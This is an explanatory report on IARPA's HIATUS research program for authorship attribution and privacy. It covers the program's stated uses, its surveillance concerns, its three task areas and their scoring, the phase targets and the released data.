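# The design of IARPA's HIATUS program on authorship attribution and privacy

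## What was HIATUS for, and why did US intelligence agencies want it?

HIATUS, short for Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure, is a research program that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in late 2022. Its purpose was to develop software that recognises an author by writing style, and software that rewrites a text so that its style no longer reveals the author. Both kinds had to explain their results to a human user. IARPA is the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

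IARPA describes its job as funding high-risk research and passing the results to the intelligence agencies, which put them to use. It runs no intelligence operations itself, and it traces its founding to 2007, in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Its programs last three to five years and have measurable goals and independent testers. Program managers serve limited terms to bring in fresh ideas and keep any program from becoming permanent. IARPA's *HIATUS Proposers’ Day*, the slides from a January 2022 briefing for possible bidders, lists these rules and reports that 70% of completed research moves on to government partners. Timothy McKinnon managed HIATUS.

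Authorship attribution means judging from the text alone whether the same author wrote two or more documents. McKinnon said in Defense One's *AI Could Match 'Fingerprints' of Texts To Their Authors* that if you asked a hundred people to describe in a sentence or two how to open a door, you would get about a hundred different answers. One person might write "Turn the knob and push." Another might write "To get in, you'll want to twist the knob first, then push." The second writer opens with the purpose, addresses the reader and uses a contraction. Each of these habits is common, but a person who keeps to all of them across emails, reviews and forum posts leaves a pattern that software can match, which McKinnon called a "written fingerprint". Writing is less stable than a fingerprint, though, because people write differently to a bank than to a friend. The program's central technical problem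 was finding the habits that stay the same despite such changes.

Authorship privacy, also called authorship obfuscation, works on the same habits in reverse. The software changes them and tries to keep the meaning.

### The uses IARPA named

IARPA's public call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), says in one sentence that attribution would help agencies understand and combat malicious information campaigns online, fight human trafficking and identify counterintelligence risks, among other uses. The stated purpose of the privacy work was to protect people and groups who would be in personal danger if they were exposed. The passage gives no worked example and doesn't explain how writing style would help with counterintelligence, the work of countering foreign spying. One plausible use is to compare an anonymous message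 with the known writing of employees, which is also how an agency would look for a leaker.

Shortly before the call came out, McKinnon went further, telling a reporter that the effort was "potentially game-changing for tracking disinformation campaigns". He gave the example of a campaign that runs on machine-generated text, where the software might detect that a machine wrote the posts and might help show which groups were behind them. In the announcement, IARPA asks for software that handles both human and machine authors, but does not connect machine text to influence campaigns in its list of uses. That link comes from McKinnon and the bidders' slides.

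The second half of his example is harder. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current general-purpose models to name the source of machine-written stories, news articles and op-eds. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right developer for 98% of the texts that came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and for about 20% of those from eight other laboratories. Even a correct answer identifies only the company that made the model. Anyone with an account could have typed the prompt, so an analyst would still need some sign of the operator in the text, such as a recurring theme or a habit of editing.

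The list of uses also changes with the audience. ODNI's launch release, *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), calls the influence campaigns "foreign malign influence activities" and omits trafficking. The program's web page, IARPA's *HIATUS*, omits trafficking too. GSA's *Experiments*, a page on which the General Services Administration, which supplies shared services to the rest of the government, presents HIATUS to other agencies, lists trafficking again and adds online fraud. It describes the program as serving law enforcement as well as intelligence.

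These statements describe the program's purpose. Little is public about how agencies use its work in practice, and IARPA prefers it that way. Defense One reported that IARPA officials avoid detailed speculation about future uses. In slides for bidders, IARPA told contractors to discuss any sensitivities with the program manager before publishing, and gave "speculation on IC [intelligence community] use cases" as one example.

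### The trilemma

Authorship attribution was already an established field in 2022, so IARPA had to justify a new program. It argued that analysts want a method that takes little human labour, uses a wide range of stylistic evidence, and gives reasons a person can check, but that every existing method lacked one of these. IARPA called this the HIATUS trilemma.

A trained linguist who compares texts by hand can explain their conclusions, but the work is slow and few people can do it. Older statistical methods, such as logistic regression, are fast and easier to interpret. However, they use only features chosen in advance, such as the frequency of small words like "of" and "but", and they need a lot of writing from each author. McKinnon added that they scale poorly across genres. Neural language models, which learn from huge collections of text, detect far more patterns and perform best, but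 they are too complex for anyone to audit.

The lack of an audit matters because a model can identify an author correctly for a bad reason. It may match two posts by the same person only because both are about carburettors, and it will then fail when that person writes about something else. McKinnon wanted users to be able to check that a system was "not picking up on spurious stuff".

Software of the time could explain a prediction to some extent by highlighting the words that had most influenced it. IARPA ruled that this was not enough, because a highlighted span is a place in the text and not a linguistic feature. If a system highlights "you'll" in the sentence about the door, the analyst learns which word influenced the model, but not whether the contraction or the direct address counted. Some habits, such as stating the purpose before the action, cannot be found in any single word. *Latent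 Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2024), which HIATUS partly funded, makes the same point about methods that score words one by one. Such scores are easy to interpret when the task is to tell praise from complaint, but much less useful when the evidence lies in syntax or in the organisation of a text.

Their own experiment gave a rough measure of the trade-off in the trilemma. They grouped authors who lay close together inside a neural attribution model, had a language model describe each group's style in plain words, and then made predictions using only a document's similarity to those groups. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Their better model had a rate of 0.02, and the readable version raised it by 0.04. Two ready-made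 lists of style features, used instead of the groups, raised it by 0.14 and 0.20, and randomly chosen points also raised it by 0.20. These results come from one model on one collection of forum posts, but they support IARPA's complaint about features fixed in advance and its decision to exclude approaches that relied exclusively on them.

The trilemma looks less severe in late 2026 than it did in 2022. The general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested give written reasons with quotations. Another model checked 5,414 factual claims from such explanations against web sources and found support for 95.9% of them. The audit problem is smaller but remains, because a true statement about a text may not be the actual basis for the model's answer.

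### Why one program for two opposed aims

In *HIATUS* (2022), an article published a week after the program's launch, IARPA concedes that the program's two goals, identifying writers and hiding their identities, seem at first glance to cancel each other out.

The scientific reason for studying attribution and privacy together was that both depend on knowing which habits stay with a writer across topics and genres. Software needs this knowledge whether it is matching a writer's documents or disguising the writer. IARPA considered privacy the larger problem because a privacy system must find these habits and also write a fluent replacement with the same meaning. The privacy techniques available in 2022 were crude. Some expanded "isn't" to "is not" by rule, others machine-translated the text into another language and back, and the results needed a lot of human repair.

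The other answer concerned incentives. Each performer, IARPA's word for a research team under contract, had to build an attribution system and a privacy system on a shared representation of style. Independent testers then ran each team's disguised texts through rival teams' attribution systems. A privacy tool tested against only one fixed detector can succeed with shallow changes, such as altering contractions if the detector counts them. A rival team that is free to adapt will look for deeper habits, so the tool has to disguise those too. IARPA expected this pressure to improve both systems and, above all, the representation of style they shared.

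The privacy work therefore served attribution as well as protecting authors. IARPA wanted disguised writing to withstand attribution, but it also wanted attribution systems that could identify an author despite the disguise, so every good disguise was also useful for improving those systems.

### The surveillance objection

Writing style does not indicate whether an author ought to be exposed, so software that can link a trafficker's advertisements can also link a dissident's essays. It can also match a confidential source's message to the source's published work, or connect a pseudonymous post about an illness to the same person's professional blog.

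In their ethics statement, Alshomary and colleagues, who are researchers in the program, acknowledge that attribution models can reveal who wrote texts online and so raise privacy concerns. They respond that explanations let users see when a prediction is baseless. This addresses the danger of a wrong match but does not protect a writer whom the software identifies correctly.

They have little evidence even that explanations help people catch wrong matches. In 40 trials, half with explanations and half without, they showed four annotators a text and three candidates, one of them by the same author. When the model had chosen correctly, the annotators' individual accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 without explanations and from 0.71 to 0.83 with them. The model chose wrongly in a fifth of cases, and in those the annotators also failed, with or without explanations. The sample is tiny, but these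 are the cases in which an innocent person would be blamed, and catching them was one of IARPA's main reasons for wanting explanations.

HIATUS may add less to the danger now that commercial models can do some of the same work. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no list of suspects and no web access. It named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. An agency hardly needs a special program to identify prolific writers like these. But the models succeed because they absorbed the person's earlier writing in training, and Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as wholly unfamiliar. HIATUS software compares documents with a sample that the user supplies, so it doesn't need the author's writing in its training data and can,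 in principle, identify obscure writers whom the commercial models miss.

IARPA's reply to the objection is mostly in the program's design. Every team had to work on privacy as a full task, and the stated aim was to help endangered writers. IARPA limited the research to text, excluding methods that use timestamps, network structure or images. Contractors had to gather data lawfully, respect websites' terms of service and policies on the privacy of US persons, and submit a plan for protecting personal data. According to the bidders' slides, teams also had to remove personal identifiers from their development data and get approval or a waiver from an ethics board.

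These rules do constrain the research, but they don't limit how an agency uses the finished software. An agency can combine the software's output with whatever timestamps and account records it already holds. The data rules cover only what contractors collect, so they don't restrict whose writing an analyst later feeds in. IARPA also asked for modular systems whose components the government could add or remove to suit its needs, so an agency can use the attribution components without the privacy ones.

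The way the tools are distributed further weakens the privacy answer. IARPA's March 2024 fact sheet, *HIATUS* (2024), reports that the program was already looking for ways to hand over technology early. GSA offers the attribution and privacy systems free to federal agencies and their contractors, reports that several agencies have already received some of the program's products, and invites new uses. The offer does not extend to dissidents like the one in the announcement, who benefit indirectly through published research, which IARPA encouraged. They could use an ordinary AI model to disguise their writing instead, but the protection is incomplete. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide their authors, Opus 5.5's success rate at attributing Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 before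 the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward.

A government could also use the privacy tool to conceal where an official message came from. The Sociable, an online news outlet, raised this possibility and quoted a former National Security Agency employee on the tactic of flooding a channel with noise until people doubt everything in it. This is speculation about HIATUS, and IARPA has not named disguising official messages as a use, though the software would work for that purpose.

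Limits on either use have to come from outside the program. ODNI's civil liberties office examines the purpose, legal authority and data behind ODNI's projects and works with their managers to add protections where needed, according to ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2024). It reviews issues at other intelligence agencies only when they fall within ODNI's responsibilities for the whole intelligence community. A police investigator or contractor who gets the software through GSA's offer works under a different agency's rules.

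## What did each team have to build, and how was it scored?

IARPA required each team to build software for three task areas (TAs). TA1 represents the style of a text as numbers, TA2 uses those numbers to find other texts by the same author, and TA3 rewrites a text so that a system like TA2 can't match it to the author's other texts.

For the program's data, one person hired to write in several genres wrote both a set of instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news item about the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) prints the opening lines of both beside two texts by other people, one on making a rug at home and one on media coverage of the war in Ukraine. Software should pair the tie-back instructions with the earthquake item, but if it relies on subject and format, it will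 pair them with the rug text.

The program calls the tie-back instructions the query, meaning the writing sample that the user supplies. It calls the earthquake story the needle and the documents by other people the haystack.

### TA1: from text to a point

TA1 turns the instructions into a list of numbers, which are coordinates in a stylistic feature space. IARPA required that texts by the same author land near each other and far from other authors' texts, whatever their genre or topic. Teams could otherwise design the space as they liked, as long as they supplied a way to calculate how similar two points are. IARPA also wanted teams to use both habits that identify a writer only within one genre and habits that identify the writer in any genre.

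Agarwal and colleagues, from the University of Southern California, one of the program's teams, start with a general language model, which produces a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the instructions. Their software averages these lists and compresses the result to half its length to produce the point. It compares two texts by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products.

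An off-the-shelf model places texts largely by subject, so the team has to retrain it. It feeds the model batches of texts, two from each author, and adjusts the model to make this quantity small for every text:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the text's similarity to the other text by its author, each s⁻ is its similarity to a text by someone else, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss weights the most similar texts by other people. The loss is small when s⁺ is much larger than every s⁻.

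IARPA's main score for TA1 was success at k (S@k), the share of queries for which at least one needle appears among the top k results. For example, there might be five queries, and the highest-ranked needle in each might come 1st, 3rd, 6th, 12th and 40th. Only one query has a needle in first place, so S@1 is 1/5, or 0.20. Three have one in the top eight, so S@8 is 3/5, or 0.60, and the other two count equally as misses.

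A system also earns nothing for finding a second needle. In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) count this as an advantage over recall, the share of an author's documents that the system finds. If a writer had sixteen needles, a system returning a list of eight could never score above one half on recall. S@8 suits an analyst who has time to read eight documents and needs one good lead.

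An experiment by Fincke and Boschee illustrates how hard the tie-back problem is. They trained a model on the two documents by each author that were least alike in topic, and filled each batch with different authors who wrote about similar topics. This made topic a misleading cue, so the model had to use others. When the query and needle came from the same genre, S@8 rose from 0.570 to 0.664. The gain was larger when the genres differed, from 0.225 to 0.367, but the system still failed on most of those queries.

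### TA2: from a ranking to a decision

TA2 had to handle queries whose author wrote nothing in the collection, because a ranked list puts some document first even when none match. IARPA confirmed in *Industry Questions and Government Responses* (2022), a set of answers to bidders, that some test queries would have no match. TA2 therefore gives each document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the query's author also wrote it, and the user accepts every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

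IARPA scored this by the true accept rate at a fixed false accept rate (TAR@FAR). For example, a collection might have five documents by the query's author and 20 by other people. The system gives the five real matches scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.40, and the three highest scores among the other documents are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts two of the 20 wrong documents and four of the five real matches, so its true accept rate is 80% at a false accept rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 excludes one more wrong document and one more real match, which lowers the false accept rate to 5% and the true accept rate to 60%.

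Even at these rates, a system returns many wrong documents when real matches are rare. In a collection of 10,000 documents with five real matches, a false accept rate of 10%, IARPA's starting target, means about 1,000 wrong documents returned along with four of the five real matches. At 1%, there are still about 100 wrong documents. TA2 therefore works as a filter, and a person has to judge the documents it returns.

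A model can judge a pair of texts better by reading both together, which Agarwal and colleagues' system does in a second stage. For 100 queries and 50,000 candidates, TA1 requires only one pass per text, or 50,100 in all, while reading every pair would take five million. The system therefore uses the points to draw up a shortlist and reads only the shortlisted pairs. It also needed unusual training examples. Search engines are trained on wrong answers that resemble the query, which here would mean more craft instructions. The model learned too little from these, and the best results came from adding texts that resembled the needle and texts chosen at random. The whole system beat Fincke and Boschee's by 22.3 points of S@8 on long texts and by 34.4 on medium-length ones.

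### TA3: moving the point without wrecking the text

Suppose the writer of the tie-back instructions doesn't want anyone to connect them with the earthquake story. TA3 has to rewrite the instructions so that a rival team's TA2 no longer links the two. In its slides for bidders, IARPA asked for output that was safe, sound and sensical, which means it defeats attribution, reads fluently and preserves the original content.

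The safety score is the relative fall in the rival's TAR@FAR caused by the rewriting. If the rival accepts 80% of real matches before the rewriting and 40% after it, at the same false accept rate, the fall is (80 − 40) / 80, or 50%. The measure originally proposed in the slides was the average of one divided by the needle's rank (1 for first place, 0.05 for twentieth), with a fixed ceiling that the rival's average must not exceed. A poor enough rival would have stayed under that ceiling even if TA3 had changed nothing.

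If safety were the only measure, a team could win by deleting the text. The testers therefore planned to use software and human judges to check fluency and meaning, and to penalise teams whose output failed. IARPA's definition of fluency included fitting the genre, so craft instructions rewritten as flawless legal prose would fall short. Its definition of meaning could include what a sentence implies as well as what it states. The passing marks for both were not set in the announcement and were to be decided later.

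The program also limited human labour. Each privacy system had to run both fully automatically and with some human help. For the assisted runs, the testers would measure a baseline of effort, in edits or in time, and allow only a share of it, which was one half in the first phase. If the baseline were 40 minutes per document, for example, the limit would be 20. The testers supplied the editors, so no team could raise its score by using more skilled ones.

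TA3 also had to keep an author's rewritten texts consistent with one another, so that five disguised documents by one person would not look like the work of five people. To test this, the testers would run all of an author's documents through TA3, keep one as a query, put the rest into a collection and have rival teams' TA1 systems rank that collection against the query. The higher the author's other documents ranked, the more consistent the disguise. This consistency would help someone who posts under a pseudonym and wants regular readers to recognise it. It also creates a risk that IARPA does not discuss. Texts that still match each other remain linked, so if the writer of one is identified, the writer of all five is too.

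In March 2022 a bidder asked whether a system could rewrite texts by many people so that they all seemed to come from one anonymous author. IARPA said no and required rewritten texts by different people to remain stylistically distinct.

The answer ruled out the easiest solution, which was to turn every text into the same bland, correct prose. That would remove most personal habits and read well, and it might pass the consistency test, because five bland texts by one person resemble each other. But it would also make different people look like a single author, and anyone who knew the system's style could tell that a text had been rewritten. After the clarification, TA3 teams had to move each author's documents together to a new place in the feature space, with a different place for each author. This requires inventing a plausible new style for every person as well as erasing the old one.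 However, the announcement describes no separate score for distinctness, and the consistency test would detect a uniform style only if the collection also held other people's rewritten texts.

### Why the score depends on the rivals

At the start of the program, each team was to receive the testers' evaluation software so that it could test its own TA2 against its own TA3. At the official milestones, each team's systems faced those of other teams on hidden documents. IARPA expected this contest to push TA2 and TA3, and the TA1 they share, towards deeper habits of style.

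The drawback is that a privacy score depends on both the privacy system and the attribution system it is tested against. One TA3 system might cut a weak attribution system's true accept rate from 40% to 20%, a relative fall of 50%, and a strong one's from 90% to 72%, a relative fall of 20%. If all the attribution systems in the program are mediocre, the privacy scores will be inflated.

An attacker's success depends on knowledge of the disguise as well as general skill. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) describes an attribution system built for disguised texts, which brought accuracy back to within 5% of its level on undisguised ones. *TAROT* (2024), which presents a rewriting method, argues that a realistic attacker can probably identify the tool and run it. It therefore tests the method against attackers who retrain on its output,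 either alone or mixed equally with original texts. HIATUS teams did not receive one another's software. Their attribution systems could adapt to the hidden documents during the test, but without author labels, so they had less information about each disguise than an attacker who had obtained the tool. The official scores therefore probably overstated how well TA3's systems would protect authors from such an attacker.

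The scores also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues reported gains on the same program's data about a year after Fincke and Boschee's system, and a disguise that worked against the older system has not thereby been tested against the newer one. The scores also don't cover human readers. *Keep It Private* (2024), which presents a rewriting system that HIATUS partly funded, acknowledges that its evaluation used only automatic attribution and did not explore how people with different levels of expertise would judge the results.

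### Explanations, and how to test them

IARPA intended the explanations accompanying TA2 and TA3 for two kinds of user. A non-expert analyst would use an explanation to follow the system's reasoning, judge how far to trust a match and spot spurious matches. An expert linguist would use it as a starting point for a much more detailed analysis of the texts. On the privacy side, the explanation would show a user whether any identifying habits remained and where to edit.

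IARPA suggested two ways to test whether explanations did this. Testers could have people re-rank a system's highest-ranked documents using only the explanations, then compare the accuracy of the two rankings. If the explanation for the earthquake story contains real evidence, a person should be able to put that story near the top without relying on the system's score. Alternatively, people could use the explanations to edit highly ranked documents until attribution failed, and testers could measure the drop in performance as they would for TA3. The editing test is more rigorous. If an explanation attributes a match to exclamation marks but removing them changes nothing, the explanation was wrong about the system, even if it sounded sensible.

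Neither test was binding. IARPA left the actual metric for the teams and testers to design during the first phase, because a suitable measure would depend on the kinds of explanation that teams produced. Teams were to submit proposals in month 7, discuss a combined framework in month 11 and receive the final protocol in month 18. This was reasonable for a problem with no accepted measure, but it meant that explanations were not scored in the first phase and that the teams helped design the measure used to judge them. IARPA's March 2024 fact sheet also lists government partners among the designers but gives no metric.

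Published studies from the program's researchers and others give a sense of what such an exam could detect. In 2024, Alshomary and colleagues built software that gives the user a fixed description of a text's style, drawn from the group of authors nearest to it in the feature space. The software compiled 1,470 style features, from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations". To check that the descriptions fitted, three people rated features for 40 new documents on a scale from 1 (never applies) to 3 (applies often). Features from the nearest group averaged 2.41, and those from the least similar group averaged 2.10. The descriptions fitted only slightly better than mismatched ones, and many were loose enough to fit almost any document.

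The explanations did influence people. In the matching trials described earlier, agreement between annotators rose from 0.03 without explanations to 0.45 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that the annotators became more accurate, because an explanation that steered everyone to the same wrong candidate would also raise agreement.

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compared these static descriptions with an interactive tool. Users can view the feature space as a two-dimensional map, zoom in on a region, ask which writing habits its authors share, and highlight each habit in the texts. A language model identifies some of the habits, and software that counts grammatical features identifies others.

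Three graduate students each did ten tasks, five with static explanations and then five with the tool. In every task they saw a mystery author, three candidates and the model's choice, and had to decide whether the model was right. The model was right in three of the five tasks in each set.

| Measure | Static explanations | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, each student | 100%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 80%, 100% |
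| Confidence when the model was right (1 to 5) | 4.7, 3.3, 4.7 | 5.0, 4.7, 5.0 |
| Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 5) | 5.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.5 |
| Overlap in the style features students chose as relevant | 3% | 38% |

The students rated the tool's explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and the static ones 1 or 2, but made 13 correct decisions out of 15 with each. Alshomary and colleagues put more emphasis on the students' confidence, which with the tool was lower when the model was wrong. They take this as a sign that explanations of wrong predictions made less sense, as they should. But the students were reporting confidence in their own decisions. The student who scored 100% with static explanations rejected both wrong predictions with full confidence, which is what an agency would want. The lower confidence with the tool is therefore not clearly an improvement.

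The design also favoured the tool. The students always used it second, after they had practised, and one of the researchers demonstrated it to them beforehand. All three students already knew the field. The higher overlap may partly reflect the format, since the tool lists short named features while the static version is a paragraph of prose. The students could read the texts themselves and edited nothing, so the study did not use either of IARPA's suggested tests. It is unclear whether HIATUS funded the work. The paper has no funding acknowledgement, although three of its six authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which credits a HIATUS contract.

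*Who's the Author?*, by Bao, Baumler and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, in which 95 people received either rewritten examples that illustrated a style or written reasons based on features. Neither improved their overall accuracy at identifying authors. This result deserves more weight than the gains in the 2024 trials, which had four participants, though those trials tested different kinds of explanation.

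Testers can also check an explanation against the text. In *CAVE*, Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024) at the University of Southern California trained a small model to compare two texts on eight aspects of style and give a verdict on each. Three annotators checked its explanations for 150 pairs. All three agreed that the cited details were in the texts for 77.8% of the comparisons. For punctuation, the easiest aspect to check by eye, all three agreed on only 63 of the 150 pairs. The explanations scored nearly perfectly on an automatic check of whether they agreed with the model's final answers, so an explanation can be consistent with its conclusion and still cite evidence that isn't in the texts.

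Both papers by Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how the model reached its prediction, since a separate process produces them afterward. The *IXAM* paper proposes editing the texts and checking whether the prediction changes, which is close to IARPA's editing test.

*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that makes the readable evidence part of the decision. The system counts grammatical features that anyone can verify in the text and calculates a similarity between −1 and 1. A neural model then adds a correction. If the features give 0.2 and the correction is 0.4, the final score is 0.6. When the verdict is "same author", the readable features' share of the decision is calculated as (1 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.4), or 75%. On Reddit comments,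 the features alone ranked a same-author pair above a different-author pair 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the best neural model and 80% for the combination.

That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for evidence a linguist could check, but the measure of readability is generous. If the features give a similarity of exactly zero, which favours neither answer, a correction of 0.5 still leaves a readable share of 67%, even though the correction is unexplained.

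## How did the three phases make the problem harder?

IARPA wanted software that could handle any text intelligence agencies come across, but the teams were to start with long English documents by single authors. Each later phase added shorter texts, more genres and new languages. IARPA announced the schedule below in 2022, although its *Intelligence Summary* lists the first phase as 21 months.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
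|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 18 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Words per query document | over 700 | about 100–200 | about 20–30 |
| Query documents per author | 1–3 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Languages | English | English and one surprise language | the Phase 2 languages and two more surprise languages |
| Genres and domains | 20+ | 40+ | 60+ |
| Authors per document | one | one | several, in some larger documents |

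Systems receive more samples as the samples get shorter, but the total amount of text still falls. In Phase 1, a system has at least 700 words by the query's author, and over 2,100 if it receives three documents. In Phase 2, it has roughly 300 to 1,000 words. In Phase 3, seven documents of 20 words give it 140 words, and nine of 30 words give it 270.

That text also comes in pieces of a sentence or two, which can contain a contraction or an odd comma but are too short to show how a writer orders paragraphs or ends an argument. Several short pieces have one advantage over a single long one, because a habit that recurs in messages on different subjects probably comes from the writer rather than the subject.

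IARPA planned to name the surprise languages only when a phase began, and the first software was due about two months after the kick-off meeting. This favoured methods that transfer between languages over methods that specialists build by hand for each one. In April 2022, IARPA confirmed to bidders that later phases would include cross-lingual attribution. A system might be given an English text by a bilingual author and have to find the same person's texts in another language. A habit of stating the purpose before the action could carry over between languages, but a preference for "you'll" would be little help.

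IARPA made privacy harder than attribution for documents with several authors. An attribution system succeeds if it ranks texts by any one of the authors above the rest of the collection, whereas a privacy system has to hide every author.

A related problem is to find the sentence at which one author stops and another starts. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with HIATUS funding in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*. They built documents from sentences by two to four people, using one genre of the program's data at a time. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed changes and false alarms. The best result was 0.91 on science forum posts but 0.69 on instructions, where the step-by-step format leaves writers less room to differ. Real joint writing is probably harder because co-authors smooth the transitions between their parts, and Sung and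 colleagues acknowledge that current datasets lack such transitions.

### The targets and their revision

IARPA set these targets in the final announcement and reserved the right to change them:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, long texts (S@8 / S@1) | 85% / 30% | 90% / 60% | 95% / 80% |
| TA1, medium texts | – | 85% / 30% | 90% / 60% |
| TA1, short texts | – | – | 85% / 30% |
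| TA2, long texts (TAR@FAR) | 85%@10% | 85%@5% | 90%@1% |
| TA2, medium texts | – | 85%@10% | 85%@5% |
| TA2, short texts | – | – | 85%@10% |
| TA3, relative fall in a rival's TAR | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Human effort allowed in TA3, share of baseline | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Each text length starts with the same targets, 85% and 30% for TA1 and 85%@10% for TA2. These are harder to meet on shorter texts, since a 25-word message contains far less evidence than a 700-word article. The targets for lengths already in use also keep rising, so a Phase 3 team has to improve on long texts while it starts on short ones.

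The early privacy target was modest. If a rival accepts 85% of real matches, a 20% relative fall still leaves it accepting 68%, so most of the disguised documents remain identifiable. In Phase 3, a 70% fall from 90% leaves 27%. The allowance for human help also shrank. In the earlier example of a 40-minute baseline, the editor's time per document drops from 20 minutes to ten in Phase 2 and four in Phase 3. The stretch goal was no human effort in any phase.

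These numbers differ a good deal from the January 2022 briefing's numbers, which IARPA had called tentative. For attribution on long texts, the briefing's Phase 1 target was to accept 85% of real matches at a false accept rate of 50%. This was an easy target, since a coin toss would accept 50% of real matches at the same false accept rate. The final announcement cut the false accept rate from 50% to 10% for Phase 1, from 30% to 5% for Phase 2, and from 10% to 1% for Phase 3.

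The privacy target, by contrast, fell from phase to phase. The January ceiling on a rival's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the needle's rank) was 0.05 in Phase 1, 0.005 in Phase 2 and 0.0005 in Phase 3.

The switch to a relative fall in TAR made Phase 1 much easier, as a rough calculation shows. If a rival only just meets the TA1 target, with 30% of needles in first place and another 55% somewhere from second to eighth, its mean reciprocal rank is at least 0.30 + 0.55 × 1/8, or about 0.37. Pushing that below 0.05 takes a fall of at least 86%, whereas the final target was a fall of 20%. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. The January target for Phase 3 was close to perfection. With 400 queries, a single needle left in first place would alone have added 0.0025 to the average, five times the limit.

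### What an analyst would receive

In the earlier example of five needles among 10,000 documents, most of what the system accepts is wrong even at the strictest target. If a collection has N documents and m of them are by the query's author, the share of accepted documents that are real matches is:

share = (TAR × m) / (TAR × m + FAR × (N − m))

In that example, one in 236 accepted documents is a correct match at 85%@10%, and one in 23 is at 90%@1%. Under the January target for Phase 1, about one in 1,180 would have been correct.

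An analyst who spent two minutes on each document would need 33 hours to read the roughly 1,000 documents accepted at 85%@10%, and three and a half hours for the 100 or so accepted at 90%@1%. The Phase 3 target therefore reduces an impractical amount of reading to an afternoon's work, at least for long texts. For short texts, the target false accept rate is still 10% in Phase 3. For half of the accepted documents to be correct matches, the false accept rate would have to be about 0.045%, some 22 times lower than the strictest target. Larger collections would produce more false matches. In its slides, IARPA envisioned collections of up to millions of texts, and at a 1% false accept rate, a million documents would yield about 10,000 false matches.

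TA2 scores every document, so the analyst can read the best candidates first. This works well when the collection contains something by the author. When it doesn't, the system still returns about 100 documents at a 1% false accept rate, and all of them are wrong. The analyst can't tell this from the length of the list, and has to notice it from the scores, the explanations and the texts themselves.

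### The planned data

IARPA considered existing datasets inadequate because they typically had a fixed set of known authors, few genres and few people who wrote in more than one. Its testers would therefore collect web documents as haystacks and hire people to write documents that fitted them. They would use text-generation models to produce the machine-written equivalents.

For each language in a phase, IARPA planned a development set with about 50 human and 50 machine authors, and a hidden test set with about 200 of each. The development set would draw on at least five sources and the hidden test set on at least 20. No labelled author would appear in both, so a team couldn't score well by memorising particular authors.

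Teams never handled the hidden documents before a test. They submitted their software to the testers, who ran it on their own machines. The documents had no author names, account handles or dates, and were labeled only with a code for the collection they came from. Teams could use metadata to work out who wrote the texts in their own training data. But if a haystack document revealed its author, for instance by mentioning another post by the same person, their systems were not allowed to use that clue.

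At the end of Phases 1 and 2, the testers would also pool the datasets the teams had collected and share them with everyone. IARPA wanted later gains to come from better methods, not from larger private collections of text.

### The data IARPA released

The Phase 1 development set is public. It has 855 commissioned and 37,102 background documents, according to IARPA's guide to the June 2024 release, *HIATUS Phase 1 HRS Data* (2024). The documents fall into five collections: board game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, literature forum posts and science forum posts. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security assembled the set with IARPA and two national laboratories.

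The set supports two kinds of test. In the same-genre test, the query and the needle come from the same collection. For example, both could be board game reviews by the same person. In the cross-genre test, the needles come from every genre except the query's. The cross-genre test is much harder, as Fincke and Boschee's results, described earlier, show.

The release exceeds the plan in some respects. Agarwal and colleagues count 114 people who wrote the commissioned documents, more than twice the planned 50. However, while the file format has a field for machine authorship, the guide describes no machine-written documents to go with the commissioned ones.

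More than half of the "long" documents are also shorter than the announced minimum of 700 words. The shortest is about 350 words, and the median is 581 by the same count. For the prepared test files, the laboratory also cut every document to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), which is around 750 words of ordinary English and only slightly above the announced minimum. Each document therefore held less evidence, which made Phase 1 harder than the announcement implied.

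IARPA had promised authors from diverse backgrounds. The hired writers included native and non-native speakers of English, but 90% were under 40, two thirds were men and about half had a graduate degree. Results on this set are therefore weak evidence of how well the systems would work on older or less educated writers. The narrow sample doesn't necessarily raise the systems' scores, because writers with similar schooling may be harder to tell apart.

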